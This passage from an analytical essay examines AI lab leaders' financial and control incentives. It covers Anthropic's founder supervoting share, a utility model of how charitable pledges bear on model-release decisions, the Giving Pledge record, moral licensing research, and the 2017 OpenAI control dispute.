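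These schemes are weaker evidence of the cofounders' attitude to money than the 80% pledge is. When the company gives away its own stock, all its shareholders bear the cost, because each ends up with a smaller fraction of the company. The cofounders own about a tenth of Anthropic, so they bear about a tenth of that cost, and outside investors and staff bear most of the rest. The pledged 80% would come entirely from the cofounders' own fortunes.

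### One share with most of the votes

In August 2026 Anthropic was preparing to give its cofounders extra votes to help protect them from outside shareholder pressure, according to Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The arrangement that appeared in the October prospectus works as follows:

1. The seven cofounders own the Founder LLC. Just before the offering closed, Anthropic issued it a single share of a new class of stock, Class F.
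2. The Class F share has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, and no economic rights.
3. Holders of Class A stock, the kind the public can buy, divide the other 49.9% between them. Issuing more stock changes how they divide it but leaves the 50.1% alone.
4. Each cofounder who remains a member of the LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, however much stock they own. With seven members, four can decide.
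5. If most of the members cannot agree, the LLC splits its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders split theirs.
6. A member keeps their place as long as they hold at least 2% of the Class A shares they had when the company listed.
7. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have been members for 90 days.

Suppose stockholders are voting on a merger and 70% of the Class A votes are against it. If four cofounders are in favour, the LLC casts its whole 50.1% for the merger and it passes. If the cofounders deadlock, the LLC casts 70% of its votes against, and the merger fails with 70% of the total vote against it. With seven cofounders, a yes-or-no question can deadlock only if somebody abstains. A deadlock becomes more likely if one cofounder leaves, because the remaining six could split three to three.

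In the filing, as quoted by Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes the business as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that exempts it from some of the exchange's requirements for independent directors.

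However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. In board elections, the 50.1% counts only toward the remaining seats.

Founders of other technology companies often have extra votes too. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. But the extra votes usually belong to shares that the founder personally owns, so a founder who gives away enough of them loses control. At Anthropic the votes belong to the one share that the LLC holds, and a cofounder needs only a token holding to keep a say in how the LLC uses it.

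The table shows how far the cofounders' financial stake could shrink while they kept the same votes, assuming about 18 billion fully diluted shares after the offering.

| Situation | Shares held by LLC members | Fraction of the company | Votes from the Class F share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the offering | 1.66 billion | about 9% | 50.1% |
| All seven give away 80% | 332 million | about 1.8% | 50.1% |
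| All seven keep only the required 2% | 33 million | about 0.2% | 50.1% |
| Three members remain, each with the required 2% | 14 million | less than 0.1% | 50.1% |

In the last case, two people who agreed could direct a majority of the general vote. The three members' shares would be worth about $1.7 billion at the December 3 price, in a company worth roughly $2.2 trillion fully diluted.

A cofounder who fulfils the pledge will still own ten times the minimum shareholding needed to keep their place in the LLC. They would lose the ordinary votes on the donated shares unless they kept proxies, as Dario Amodei has done, but the Class F share makes those votes almost irrelevant.

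Under the pledge, the cofounders would therefore give up money but almost no control. A cofounder who gave away 80% of their shares, sold another 18% and kept 2% would have exposure of about 26 cents per $1,000. Their position would be close to Altman's at OpenAI, with almost no financial stake in the company but a large say in running it.

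## What a giving pledge does to a leader's incentives

Anthropic's cofounders own the shares they have pledged until they hand them over. If the share price falls before then, they will have less to keep and less to give. Whether a pledge makes a leader more patient about safety therefore depends on how much they care about keeping money and how much they care about giving it away.

### Splitting a $2 billion loss

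Suppose a cofounder owns 1.4% of Anthropic, about what each held before the offering, and the stake is worth $20 billion at the offer price. The stake gains or loses $14 for every $1,000 change in the company's value. If the cofounder has pledged 80% of it, $2.80 of that change falls on the shares they mean to keep and $11.20 on the shares meant for charity.

Suppose that delaying a model for more safety tests would cut the company's value by 10%. The cofounder's stake would lose about $2 billion, with $0.4 billion coming from their own fortune and $1.6 billion from their future giving. The $2.80 is slightly less than the $3.40 for the median S&P 500 chief executive in 2014. But a 10% fall would have cost that executive about $6.7 million, and the cofounder's personal loss would be about 60 times as large.

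### Why the personal motive survives

A simple formula shows when these losses would matter to the cofounder. Let *W* be the value of the stake, *p* the share of it they have pledged, and *V* the value they place on giving away a particular sum. Their overall satisfaction is

*U* = *a* ln((1 − *p*)*W*) + *bV*(*pW*),

where *a* is the weight they put on their own wealth and *b* the weight they put on giving. The logarithm, ln, means that each doubling of personal wealth adds the same satisfaction, so going from $1 billion to $2 billion feels as good as going from $2 billion to $4 billion.

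When the company's value falls by 10%, *W* becomes 0.9*W*, and the personal part of the formula changes by

*a* ln((1 − *p*)0.9*W*) − *a* ln((1 − *p*)*W*) = *a* ln(0.9) ≈ −0.105*a*.

The pledged share *p* cancels out. A cofounder who keeps everything and one who has pledged 80% lose the same satisfaction, because each loses a tenth of what they expected to keep. Giving up 80% causes a large one-time drop in the donor's satisfaction, *a* ln(0.2) or about −1.61*a*, but it doesn't make them care any less about the next 10%.

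The charitable part falls from *bV*(*pW*) to *bV*(0.9*pW*). This is a loss to a donor who has pledged, but for someone with no pledge and no plan to give, *p* is zero and the charitable part doesn't change. On these assumptions, a pledge leaves the personal reason to avoid a delay as strong as before and adds a charitable reason to want a high share price.

The added reason could be the larger of the two. If *V* is also logarithmic and the cofounder chose *p* freely, the best choice is *p* = *b*/(*a* + *b*), so a sincere 80% pledge implies that *b* is four times *a*. The 10% fall then causes a total loss of 0.53*a*, five times the personal loss alone. But someone who cares that much about giving would probably have given the money away even without announcing it, in which case the pledge only reveals a motive they already had.

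Anthropic's charitable plans depend closely on its share price. Canelakes calculates that soon after the shares began trading, the gifts promised by the company and its staff lost about $12 billion in value within two trading days, as the price fell from about $95 to $87.64.

### When a pledge does weaken the motive

The result changes if the leader has other wealth, *K*, that the pledge doesn't cover. The personal part of the formula becomes *a* ln(*K* + (1 − *p*)*W*), and *p* no longer cancels. The table shows the personal loss from a 10% fall in the value of a $20 billion stake.

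| Other wealth | Personal loss without a pledge | Personal loss after an 80% pledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105*a* | 0.105*a* |
| $0.28 billion, about what each cofounder raised in the offering | 0.104*a* | 0.098*a* |
| $4 billion, about Altman's fortune | 0.087*a* | 0.051*a* |
| $20 billion | 0.051*a* | 0.017*a* |

The cofounders are close to the top of the table, where the pledge has almost no effect on the personal motive. Once the lock-up allows it, they could move down the table by selling the 20% they intend to keep for themselves. After that, a fall in the share price would cost them nothing personally, and any remaining financial reason to avoid a delay would be to protect the value of their donations.

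The result also depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to a leader as their wealth grows. Economists describe this with a number, usually written γ, which is 0 for someone who values every dollar equally and 1 for the logarithm above. If the leader has no other wealth, a pledge multiplies the personal loss from a given percentage fall by (1 − *p*)^(1 − γ). An 80% pledge therefore multiplies the loss by 0.2 when γ is 0, by 1 when γ is 1, and by 5 when γ is 2. It cuts the personal motive by four fifths for a leader who values every dollar equally, such as one competing for a place on the rich list. When γ is above 1, the pledge strengthens the motive, although for a leader with billions left the loss may be too small to notice with or without the pledge.

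Some leaders may have stopped caring about making more money, as Altman implied when he said there was no more "stuff" he wanted. A person who would live the same way on $3.6 billion as on $4 billion has no personal financial reason to resist the delay, with or without a pledge. If they have pledged, though, the delay would reduce their giving by $1.6 billion, so a pledge can only make the share price matter more to them.

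An altruist should also count the harm that the delay prevents. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, the lost $1.6 billion would have saved 320,000 people, or one in 25,000 of the world's population. Counting only lives, the delay is therefore worth the loss if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.004 percentage points. For all seven cofounders together, the threshold is about 0.03 points. Someone who puts the extinction risk from AI near 1% and thinks the delay would remove a tenth of it expects a reduction of about 0.1 points, which is well above both thresholds, and should accept the loss.

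The comparison is less reassuring for smaller harms. A delay that would prevent a few hundred deaths looks like a bad trade against $1.6 billion of gifts, at least to a donor who simply adds up lives. The donor can also look up the share price but has to guess the risk, which makes it tempting to guess low. In *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026), Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, objects to AI companies making such judgements at all. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," she said, arguing that the public should decide what the companies' altruistic duties are.

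### Why donors may take bigger gambles

So far the delay has had a known cost, but most release decisions are gambles. Suppose an early release would double the company's value with probability *q* and otherwise halve it. A person with logarithmic satisfaction accepts only if *q* is above one half, because doubling adds as much satisfaction as halving removes. Someone who values every dollar equally accepts if 2*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) is greater than 1, so *q* only has to be above one third. At a 40% chance of success, only the second person would release the model.

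Donors may be closer to the second person. The philosophy paper *Counterfactual Giving* explains that a $4,000 donation plausibly does about four times as much good as a $1,000 donation, whereas a $4,000 laptop is not four times as nice as a $1,000 one. Its author would take a gamble with a 70% chance of doubling the effects of their lifetime giving and a 30% chance of losing them, but would refuse the same gamble with their retirement savings.

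The paper limits this argument to donors whose gifts are tiny compared with everyone else's. It puts total US charitable giving in 2023 at $557 billion. Anthropic's cofounders had pledged about a fifth of that amount, $112 billion valued at the offer price.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and promised to give away nearly all his fortune, made the argument without that limit. In April 2022 he told Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that donors could probably spend at least $100 billion before they ran out of good uses for it, and that anyone with less should be "pretty aggressive". Wiblin suggested that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for a person spending it on themselves, but "not so crazy" for an altruist, and Bankman-Fried completely agreed. He said he had started FTX despite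 giving it only a 20% chance of any success, because 20% of a very large number was still a large number.

Bankman-Fried had described the same attitude in a December 2020 Twitter thread, which the investment firm Elm Wealth (2022) reproduces. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run, someone with $100,000 would stake $10,000 on a bet with a 10% chance of an enormous payout. Bankman-Fried said he would stake about $50,000, because the value he placed on money was "closer to linear". He also told the podcaster Patel that people trying to help the world would be over-represented among the most successful "and maybe least successful".

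The economist Tyler Cowen tested an extreme case of this idea in an interview, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Cowen, 2022). He asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the second Earth really doubled the value of the first. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, so after ten rounds it is 22% higher, but the chance that anything is left is about one in 840.

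FTX collapsed that November. Bankman-Fried had told Wiblin there was less than a 10% chance he would end up giving away under $1 billion, and had invited sceptics to check on his giving again in a year. A court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers (Confino, 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). At the sentencing, according to a report quoted in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024), Judge Kaplan called him a man willing to flip a coin over "the continued existence of life on earth" and said the customers' money was not his to use. 80,000 Hours later put a note above the interview disowning its praise of him.

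The FTX case shows the danger of a risk-loving altruist gambling with other people's money. Customers lost money on risks they had never agreed to take. The public would be in a similar position if a lab released a dangerous model because the average outcome looked good. Still, one founder's conduct can't show how donors behave in general, and an appetite for risk doesn't make anyone commit fraud.

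Other altruists had rejected Bankman-Fried's reasoning years before. Christiano (2013), in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, pointed out that when one investor loses money, other donors usually lose money too, so a small donor can't assume that others will make up the shortfall. How much risk a donor should take therefore depends on how quickly the value of giving falls as the whole cause receives more money. Tomasik thought this decline was mild for very large charities, but made an exception for long-shot gambles over hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

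Their objection is especially strong for Anthropic, where the cofounders, the staff and the company's own charitable fund all plan to give away the same stock. The release in the earlier example had a 40% chance of doubling the company's value and a 60% chance of halving it. If the good done rises with the logarithm of all the money going to a cause, a cofounder counting only their own $16 billion pledge would accept that gamble once other donors were giving more than about $23 billion to the same causes. If the cofounder counted all seven pledges, which would double or halve together, donors other than the cofounders would have to give more than about $163 billion.

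Altruists still disagree about how much risk to take. The essay *Against much financial risk tolerance* argues that most donors should take about as much financial risk as ordinary investors do. One reader replied that the value of each extra dollar given probably falls no faster than a logarithmic model implies. Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, criticises Bankman-Fried's argument but does not want to give up calculated risks or big ambitions. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have close ties to effective altruism, where most of this debate took place. They therefore probably know the arguments, but those ties don't show which side any of them takes.

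### Do billionaires keep their pledges?

All of this assumes that the leader will give the money away. The best evidence on whether billionaires do so comes from the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett founded in 2010. Signers promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. The promise has no legal force, and the organisers don't track who has kept it.

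Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) tried to track signers' giving in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, a report for the Institute for Policy Studies. Of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283%, or 166% after inflation. They had given away an average of 17.8% of their wealth. Only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away more than half, with $4.76 billion given and $2.93 billion left. The others would have had to give another $367 billion to meet the pledge immediately.

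The figures for living signers make the pledge look worse than it is. Signers may wait until they die to give, so a living billionaire who has given 18% hasn't broken any promise. The study also divides past gifts by the sum of those gifts and current wealth, so a signer's score falls as their remaining wealth grows. Someone with $2 billion who gave half of it away in 2010, and whose other half then grew by 283%, would now have $3.83 billion and would count as failing, with a score of 21%.

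The signers who have died are a better test. Eight of the 22 had given away at least half their wealth, counting bequests. Only Chuck Feeney gave away his whole fortune, $8 billion, while alive. The 22 gave 43% on average, though some estates were still unsettled. Albert Ueltschi, who made his money in aviation training, signed a month before his death in 2012. He had already moved about half his assets into trusts for his heirs, and his will would have left nothing to charity if there had been no estate tax that year.

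The Giving Pledge replied that the study by Collins and colleagues used incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations and other intermediaries (Lutz, 2025, *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett’s Giving Pledge*). The complaint about data is fair, and Collins and colleagues concede that they cannot see most gifts through donor-advised funds or private companies. But they do count gifts to foundations, and estimate that these make up $164 billion of the $206 billion that the 2010 signers have given. They object that the money can then sit in a foundation for years.

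Others defend the Giving Pledge's results more broadly. Its interim head, Taryn Jensen, said in *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon the Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026) that many signers had already met their commitments. *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Buffett calls it "quite a success". Collins himself said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) that the main problem was how fast large fortunes now grow, which he did not blame on the billionaires. Signing is also a poor guide to generosity. By Forbes's count, George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76% of his wealth, while Buffett, who did sign, has given away 30%, according to Fortune (2026).

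Signers are held to their word mainly by concern for their reputations, and breaking the pledge may now harm a reputation less than it once did. The investor Peter Thiel told the New York Times that he had "gently encouraged" signers to withdraw and that most of those he had talked to regretted joining. Only four people signed in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Some billionaires have recently been backing out, according to The Free Press.

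This record gives a rough way to discount the cofounders' 80% pledge. If they are as likely to keep it as the dead signers were (eight of 22 did), the expected gift is 29% of the stake, and $9.90 of the $14 exposure remains personal. If they instead give the same fraction of what they promised as the dead signers did on average, 86%, the gift is 69% of the stake and the personal exposure is $4.40. Neither figure is a forecast, because the cofounders are younger than most of those signers and promised more. But both exposures are well above the $2.80 that would remain if the cofounders kept their pledge in full.

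Altman and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, signed the Giving Pledge in May 2024, six months after OpenAI's board fired and reinstated Altman. Forbes estimated his fortune at $1 billion at the time. According to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman joins the ranks of Warren Buffett* (Pollard, 2024), the couple's letter expressed "immense gratitude" to the people who had built the society around them, and Altman said he wanted to fund "technology that helps create abundance for people". That description is broad enough to include fields he also invests in, such as energy.

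Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, so his pledge gives him almost no charitable reason to want a higher OpenAI valuation. The pledge applies mostly to his outside holdings, especially Helion. If OpenAI's board granted him shares, the pledge would cover those too. At least $5 billion of a $10 billion grant would be meant for charity, and he would have both a personal and a charitable interest in the company's value.

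An irrevocable gift, such as the shares Dario Amodei has put into donor-advised funds, removes the doubt about whether the leader will keep the pledge. But as long as the funds hold Anthropic stock, a fall in its price still reduces the good he can do with the gift. The charitable reason to want a high price disappears only when the funds sell the shares and put the money into something else.

### Pledges as signals

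A pledge can also change how other people see a leader. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models people who do good for three reasons: they care about others, they receive a material reward, and they want to look generous. Observers see only the deed and have to infer the reason. A reward makes the deed less informative, because a greedy person might have done it too. Publicity has a similar effect, since it attracts people who mainly want the credit.

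A revocable public pledge is a weak signal of a founder's sincerity. If half of all founders are sincere and the rest are image-seekers, and 90% of the sincere ones and 60% of the image-seekers would announce such a pledge, then an announcement should raise the estimated chance that a founder is sincere from 50% to 60%. If 60% of the sincere founders and 10% of the image-seekers would make a large irrevocable gift, such a gift should raise the estimate from 50% to 86%. These percentages are invented, but the gift is the stronger signal because it costs an image-seeker more to make than a pledge they can revoke.

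Even real gifts can cost donors less than they appear to. Collins and colleagues estimate that tax savings can reach 74 cents per dollar given, and list "a rosy reputational glow" among the benefits to donors. Fortune (2025) mentions several studies that found the Giving Pledge has helped billionaires present themselves as public-spirited. A lab that depends on trust from customers, staff and regulators may gain more from that impression than most companies would. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has benefited from being open about its values, including choices that conflict with its commercial interests, because "people who like that really like us".

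Some of the evidence favours sincerity. Olson reports that Dario Amodei was writing about how to choose between charities in a 2010 blog post, more than a decade before he had Anthropic to promote. His views on charity have also drawn criticism. In 2026, a former White House official republished a line from that post as an example of the "insane beliefs" of people at Anthropic. Someone who cared only about their image might have chosen a less controversial kind of charity.

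### Good deeds as a licence

Psychologists have proposed a more worrying effect called moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people feel entitled to behave worse afterwards. An AI lab leader who has promised billions to charity might feel less obliged to be careful with a release. In *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) asked people to write a short story about themselves using either flattering or neutral words, then gave them a chance to donate. Those who used flattering words gave $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 for the neutral group.

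*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who had just done or recalled something good behaved worse than about 62% of the comparison group. But published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals favoured positive results.

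Later work lowered the estimate further. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, used two methods to correct for the missing studies. One gave an effect of −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the other gave 0.18. They warned that the first might be too low and the second too high. Blanken and colleagues had also failed in three attempts to reproduce the results of Sachdeva and colleagues, with samples large enough to detect the expected effect.

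Moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after a good deed, may be stronger when other people see the good deed. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 experiments and found an effect of roughly 0.6 standard deviations when someone was watching and less than 0.2 when nobody was. If that is right, licensing works mainly through reputation, because people who have shown others that they are good can lapse without being judged as harshly. An announced pledge would then be riskier than a quiet gift of the same size. However, the lapses in these experiments were mostly small, such as giving a dollar or two less, and came minutes after the good deed. A lab leader decides whether to release a model months or years after making a pledge, and the pledge also gives critics a standard to hold the leader to.

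## The view that leaders want control

Anthropic's cofounders have pledged to give away most of their money while keeping a majority of the general stockholder vote. Altman runs OpenAI without any direct equity in it. Both arrangements make sense if these leaders care more about running the company than about getting rich from it.

The best argument for this view is that some leaders gave up money to stay in charge. Altman went without equity because of his seat on OpenAI's nonprofit board. If he could have had shares by leaving the board, he gave up what became billions of dollars to stay on it. Musk demanded control of OpenAI in 2017, failed to get it, and later turned down shares that came without control.

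Anthropic's cofounders are a weaker example. They have pledged a lot of money, but they didn't trade it for votes. They could have issued themselves the Class F share without any pledge.

### Why control has a price

Grossman and Hart (1988) worked out how private benefits of control affect takeovers. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 million under its present managers and $90 million under a rival, who would also get $8 million of private benefits from running it. If every share has one vote and the rival must buy them all, the rival would have to pay at least $100 million for something worth $98 million to them, so they wouldn't bid.

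Now suppose that one class of shares has all the votes but only 10% of the economic rights. The rival can buy that class for slightly more than $10 million and get shares worth $9 million plus the $8 million of private benefits. The takeover goes ahead, and the other shareholders lose $9 million. Separating votes from economic rights makes control cheaper for someone who values it for its own sake.

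Aghion and Bolton (1992) started with a founder who has an idea but no money. No contract can list every decision the company will face, so the founder and the investors have to agree on who will decide. Suppose the investors receive all the profit, and a lab can either release a model now and earn $100 million or hold it back and earn $60 million. If the founder values holding it back at $50 million, waiting is worth $110 million to the two sides together. A founder in control would wait, but investors in control would release the model for the higher profit, and the founder has no money to pay them to wait.

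If the founder valued waiting at only $20 million, releasing would be better for the two sides together, and the investors could pay the founder $30 million to agree to it. Founder control leads to the better decision in both cases, but investors may not fund the company if they expect to earn too little under it. The private benefit in this example is the satisfaction of being careful, so a leader can value control for unselfish reasons.

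### Measuring it

Dyck and Zingales (2002), in *Private Benefits of Control*, used sales of controlling blocks of shares to estimate what control is worth. The buyer of such a block gets the same dividends per share as everyone else, so any premium over the market price should reflect what the buyer expects to gain from control alone. If shares trade at $10 and a buyer pays $13 each for 40% of the company, the premium of $3 per share adds up to 12% of the company's market value.

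The 2004 version covers 393 sales in 39 countries. Control was worth 14% of a company's equity on average, ranging from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil, according to Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control*. In the United States it was worth 3% or less. Nguyen and Liu (2011), in *International private benefits of control*, studied sales from 1999 to 2007 and found that private benefits had fallen significantly over time.

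Even at 3%, control of Anthropic would be worth about $33 billion at the offer price, more than the $28 billion that all seven cofounders together plan to keep. But the estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Many of the benefits in the study are ways of taking money from other shareholders, as when insiders at Russian oil companies sold oil cheaply to firms they owned. Dyck and Zingales found smaller benefits where the law protected minority shareholders, companies paid their taxes and newspapers had many readers. A trillion-dollar lab also doesn't give its chief executive a thousand times as many opportunities to take money this way as a billion-dollar company does.

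But running most American companies brings far less influence than running a leading AI lab. Premiums on large blocks of shares also show what a buyer would pay for control, and a founder might refuse to sell at that price. Zingales found in 1995 that American shares with extra votes usually sell for only slightly more than ordinary shares, but for much more when people are competing for control of the company.

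### Rich or king

When founders raise money, they face what Wasserman (2008), in *The founder's dilemma*, called a choice between being "rich" and being "king". A founder who gives up more equity to attract cofounders, staff and investors builds a more valuable company, but more often than not the investors then replace the founder with a professional chief executive.

Lew Cirne founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997 and gave investors three of its five board seats. The board later replaced him as chief executive, and his successor sold the company for $375 million. Cirne admitted that he could never have achieved this himself, but regretted the early decisions that had led to his removal. At his next company, New Relic, he funded the business himself for as long as he could and kept control of the board. The founder of Steria, a French IT company, refused outside capital from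 the start because he wanted to be "master of his own destiny". He stayed in charge, but the company grew much more slowly.

Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, tested the trade-off on 6,130 American startups, using data collected between 2005 and 2012. He counted two levels of founder control, which were holding a majority on the board and being chief executive. Each level was associated with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower, and the difference was larger at startups at least three years old. If the two differences compound, a startup whose founder had both was worth 31% to 39% less than one whose founder had neither.

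A 31% to 39% drop in the company's value doesn't necessarily make the founder poorer by the same amount, because founders who keep control often keep more of the shares too. A founder with 30% of a $100 million company has $30 million. To have as much in a company worth $61 million to $69 million, they would need 44% to 49% of it, so a founder who kept half would be richer and still have control.

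The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Investors want board seats at promising companies, so the founders of weak startups may keep control because no investor sought it. Wasserman compared repeat responses from the same startups, which accounts for fixed differences between them, but a change in a startup's prospects could still affect both its value and its founder's position.

When founders give up control, their company might become more reckless as well as more valuable. The strategy+business article *For Startups Giving Up Control Is Key to Creating Value* notes Wasserman's warning that venture capitalists can push a company to "swing for the fences", or take big risks for a chance at a huge return.

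Leaders of frontier labs have largely escaped Wasserman's trade-off between wealth and control. Investors wanted Anthropic's shares so much that its founders could raise tens of billions of dollars and keep most of the votes. Their control is weak evidence of what they value, because they didn't have to give up much wealth to keep it.

### The fight over OpenAI in 2017

OpenAI's founders had to bargain over control when the company was small. Many of their emails are public because of Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI (2024) published some to defend itself, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines them with others from the court record. The founders wrote most of these emails privately, years before the lawsuit, which makes them better evidence than interviews. But each side chose the ones that helped its case.

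In April 2016 Musk told an aide that the power of AI should be spread widely and "not controlled by any one company or person". He said this was why the founders had created OpenAI. By the summer of 2017 they had agreed that OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power and that a for-profit company could raise the money. They then had to decide who would run it.

In late August, Brockman and Sutskever discussed terms with Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between with Musk. According to her notes, they could accept Musk having near-full control at the start if he gave the company five to ten hours a week. Their one fixed condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with power spread more widely after two or three years. Musk replied within minutes that this was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company.

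In September, Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and the other founders fill three seats, so he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He promised that "this will change quickly" as the board grew to perhaps 16 members. His four seats would then give him 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He wrote that if everyone else they had invited onto the board opposed them, they should probably lose. Messages between Brockman and Zilis describe him as "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of the shares.

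Musk's promise to share power had a gap in it. Under his proposal, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of his four appointees could therefore have blocked every newcomer, and he could have kept his majority for as long as they remained loyal. The emails don't show whether he intended this or had simply not thought it through. (He wrote in the same message that he was "super tired".)

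Sutskever and Brockman almost accepted, then sent Musk and Altman an email on September 20 titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that although he had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, the negotiation had shown that "absolute control is extremely important to you". They wrote that he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he disliked the job. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk had feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, and they now feared that Musk could.

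They had doubts about Altman too. "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," they wrote, adding that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. But they credited him with standing his ground on who would control AGI in the long term, when they had been ready to drop the matter.

Their explanation of why they had been ready to drop it is some of the best evidence in the emails against the control view. They admitted that they had let "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their equity was good enough. The prospect of money had distracted at least these two founders from the question of who would control the technology.

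Musk answered nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was "a fool who is essentially providing free funding" for their startup. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI has said that Musk withheld money during the talks and that another backer, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries and operating costs.

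By November, Brockman wanted Musk gone, writing in his private notes that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that they had a "great position of power" that could disappear very quickly, and that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company without Musk. OpenAI says its leaders considered removing Musk because his need for absolute control blocked every plan for raising money, but decided against it on moral grounds. Musk left the board in February 2018, after proposing that OpenAI merge with his carmaker, Tesla.

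OpenAI also says that Musk wanted full control because he had suffered from not having it in the past, and that he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. It says he told them he didn't care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. These claims come from his opponents in court, so they deserve less weight than his emails. If he did say this about Mars, his reason for wanting money is hard to separate from ambition.

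OpenAI says it offered Musk equity in its for-profit arm several times after he left and that he declined. His refusals seem to show that he wanted control and had little interest in money without it, but he may have thought the shares were worth little when OpenAI first offered them in 2019. In December 2018, he had put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant at 0% unless it changed dramatically.

Musk's defenders could point to his worry about Google. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) quotes a 2016 email in which Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake. The trial didn't settle what he wanted, because his claims failed on the statute of limitations, according to *The billionaires’ duel at the courthouse* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026).

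The emails show that these founders cared a great deal about who would control AGI, but their reasons are much less clear. Musk wanted to keep DeepMind from controlling it, and Sutskever and Brockman were trying to prevent Musk from doing so. Someone who fears a rival's control will make many of the same demands as someone who wants control for its own sake.

### Altman's answer about power

Of these leaders, Altman has come closest to accepting the control view. In a Vanity Fair interview in October 2026, after he had played down money, the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power. Altman said this "would be closer to true". According to Dina, he added that no other job was as interesting or had as much impact, and that he wanted to leave a mark.

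He was comparing power with money, so he conceded only that power was nearer the truth. He then gave his reasons as interest, impact and being remembered. Impact on that scale requires power, but a person can want the impact and only accept the power, or want both. In the same interview he said that OpenAI would put its mission ahead of its share price if the two conflicted, and that it was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. A chief executive who wanted control for its own sake could say the same, since putting the mission first also gives him a reason to overrule shareholders.

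Altman's other statements in 2026 were mostly warnings about concentrated power. According to PC Gamer, he wrote in an April blog post that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things", referring to the idea of "being the one to control AGI". He proposed sharing the technology widely. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in August he again warned that control of AI could end up in too few hands. These warnings are weak evidence of his own motives, because a leader who wanted power and one who feared it would both have reason to issue them.

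### Control as the power to refuse

Leaders who keep control usually say they need it for safety. Investors may want to release a profitable model that a lab's leaders consider dangerous, and only a leader whom investors can't overrule can be sure of blocking the release. Altman said in September 2026 that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), but a chief executive who had to obey shareholders couldn't promise that. Such a leader is in the same position as the founder in Aghion and Bolton's model, needing control because no contract with investors could specify in advance which AI models to hold back.

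The two motives can be told apart by whether a leader accepts outside limits that bind them personally. Suppose an outside safety board could veto any release. The leader could still refuse to release a model, and would lose only the power to release one over the board's objections. Someone who wants control purely in order to refuse should therefore have little to fear from the veto, while someone who enjoys having the final say would lose something they value.

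A second veto can also prevent many mistakes. Suppose a leader would approve 20% of dangerous models by mistake and an outside board would approve 30%. If their mistakes are independent and both must agree, only 6% get through. But a second veto would also block more safe models.

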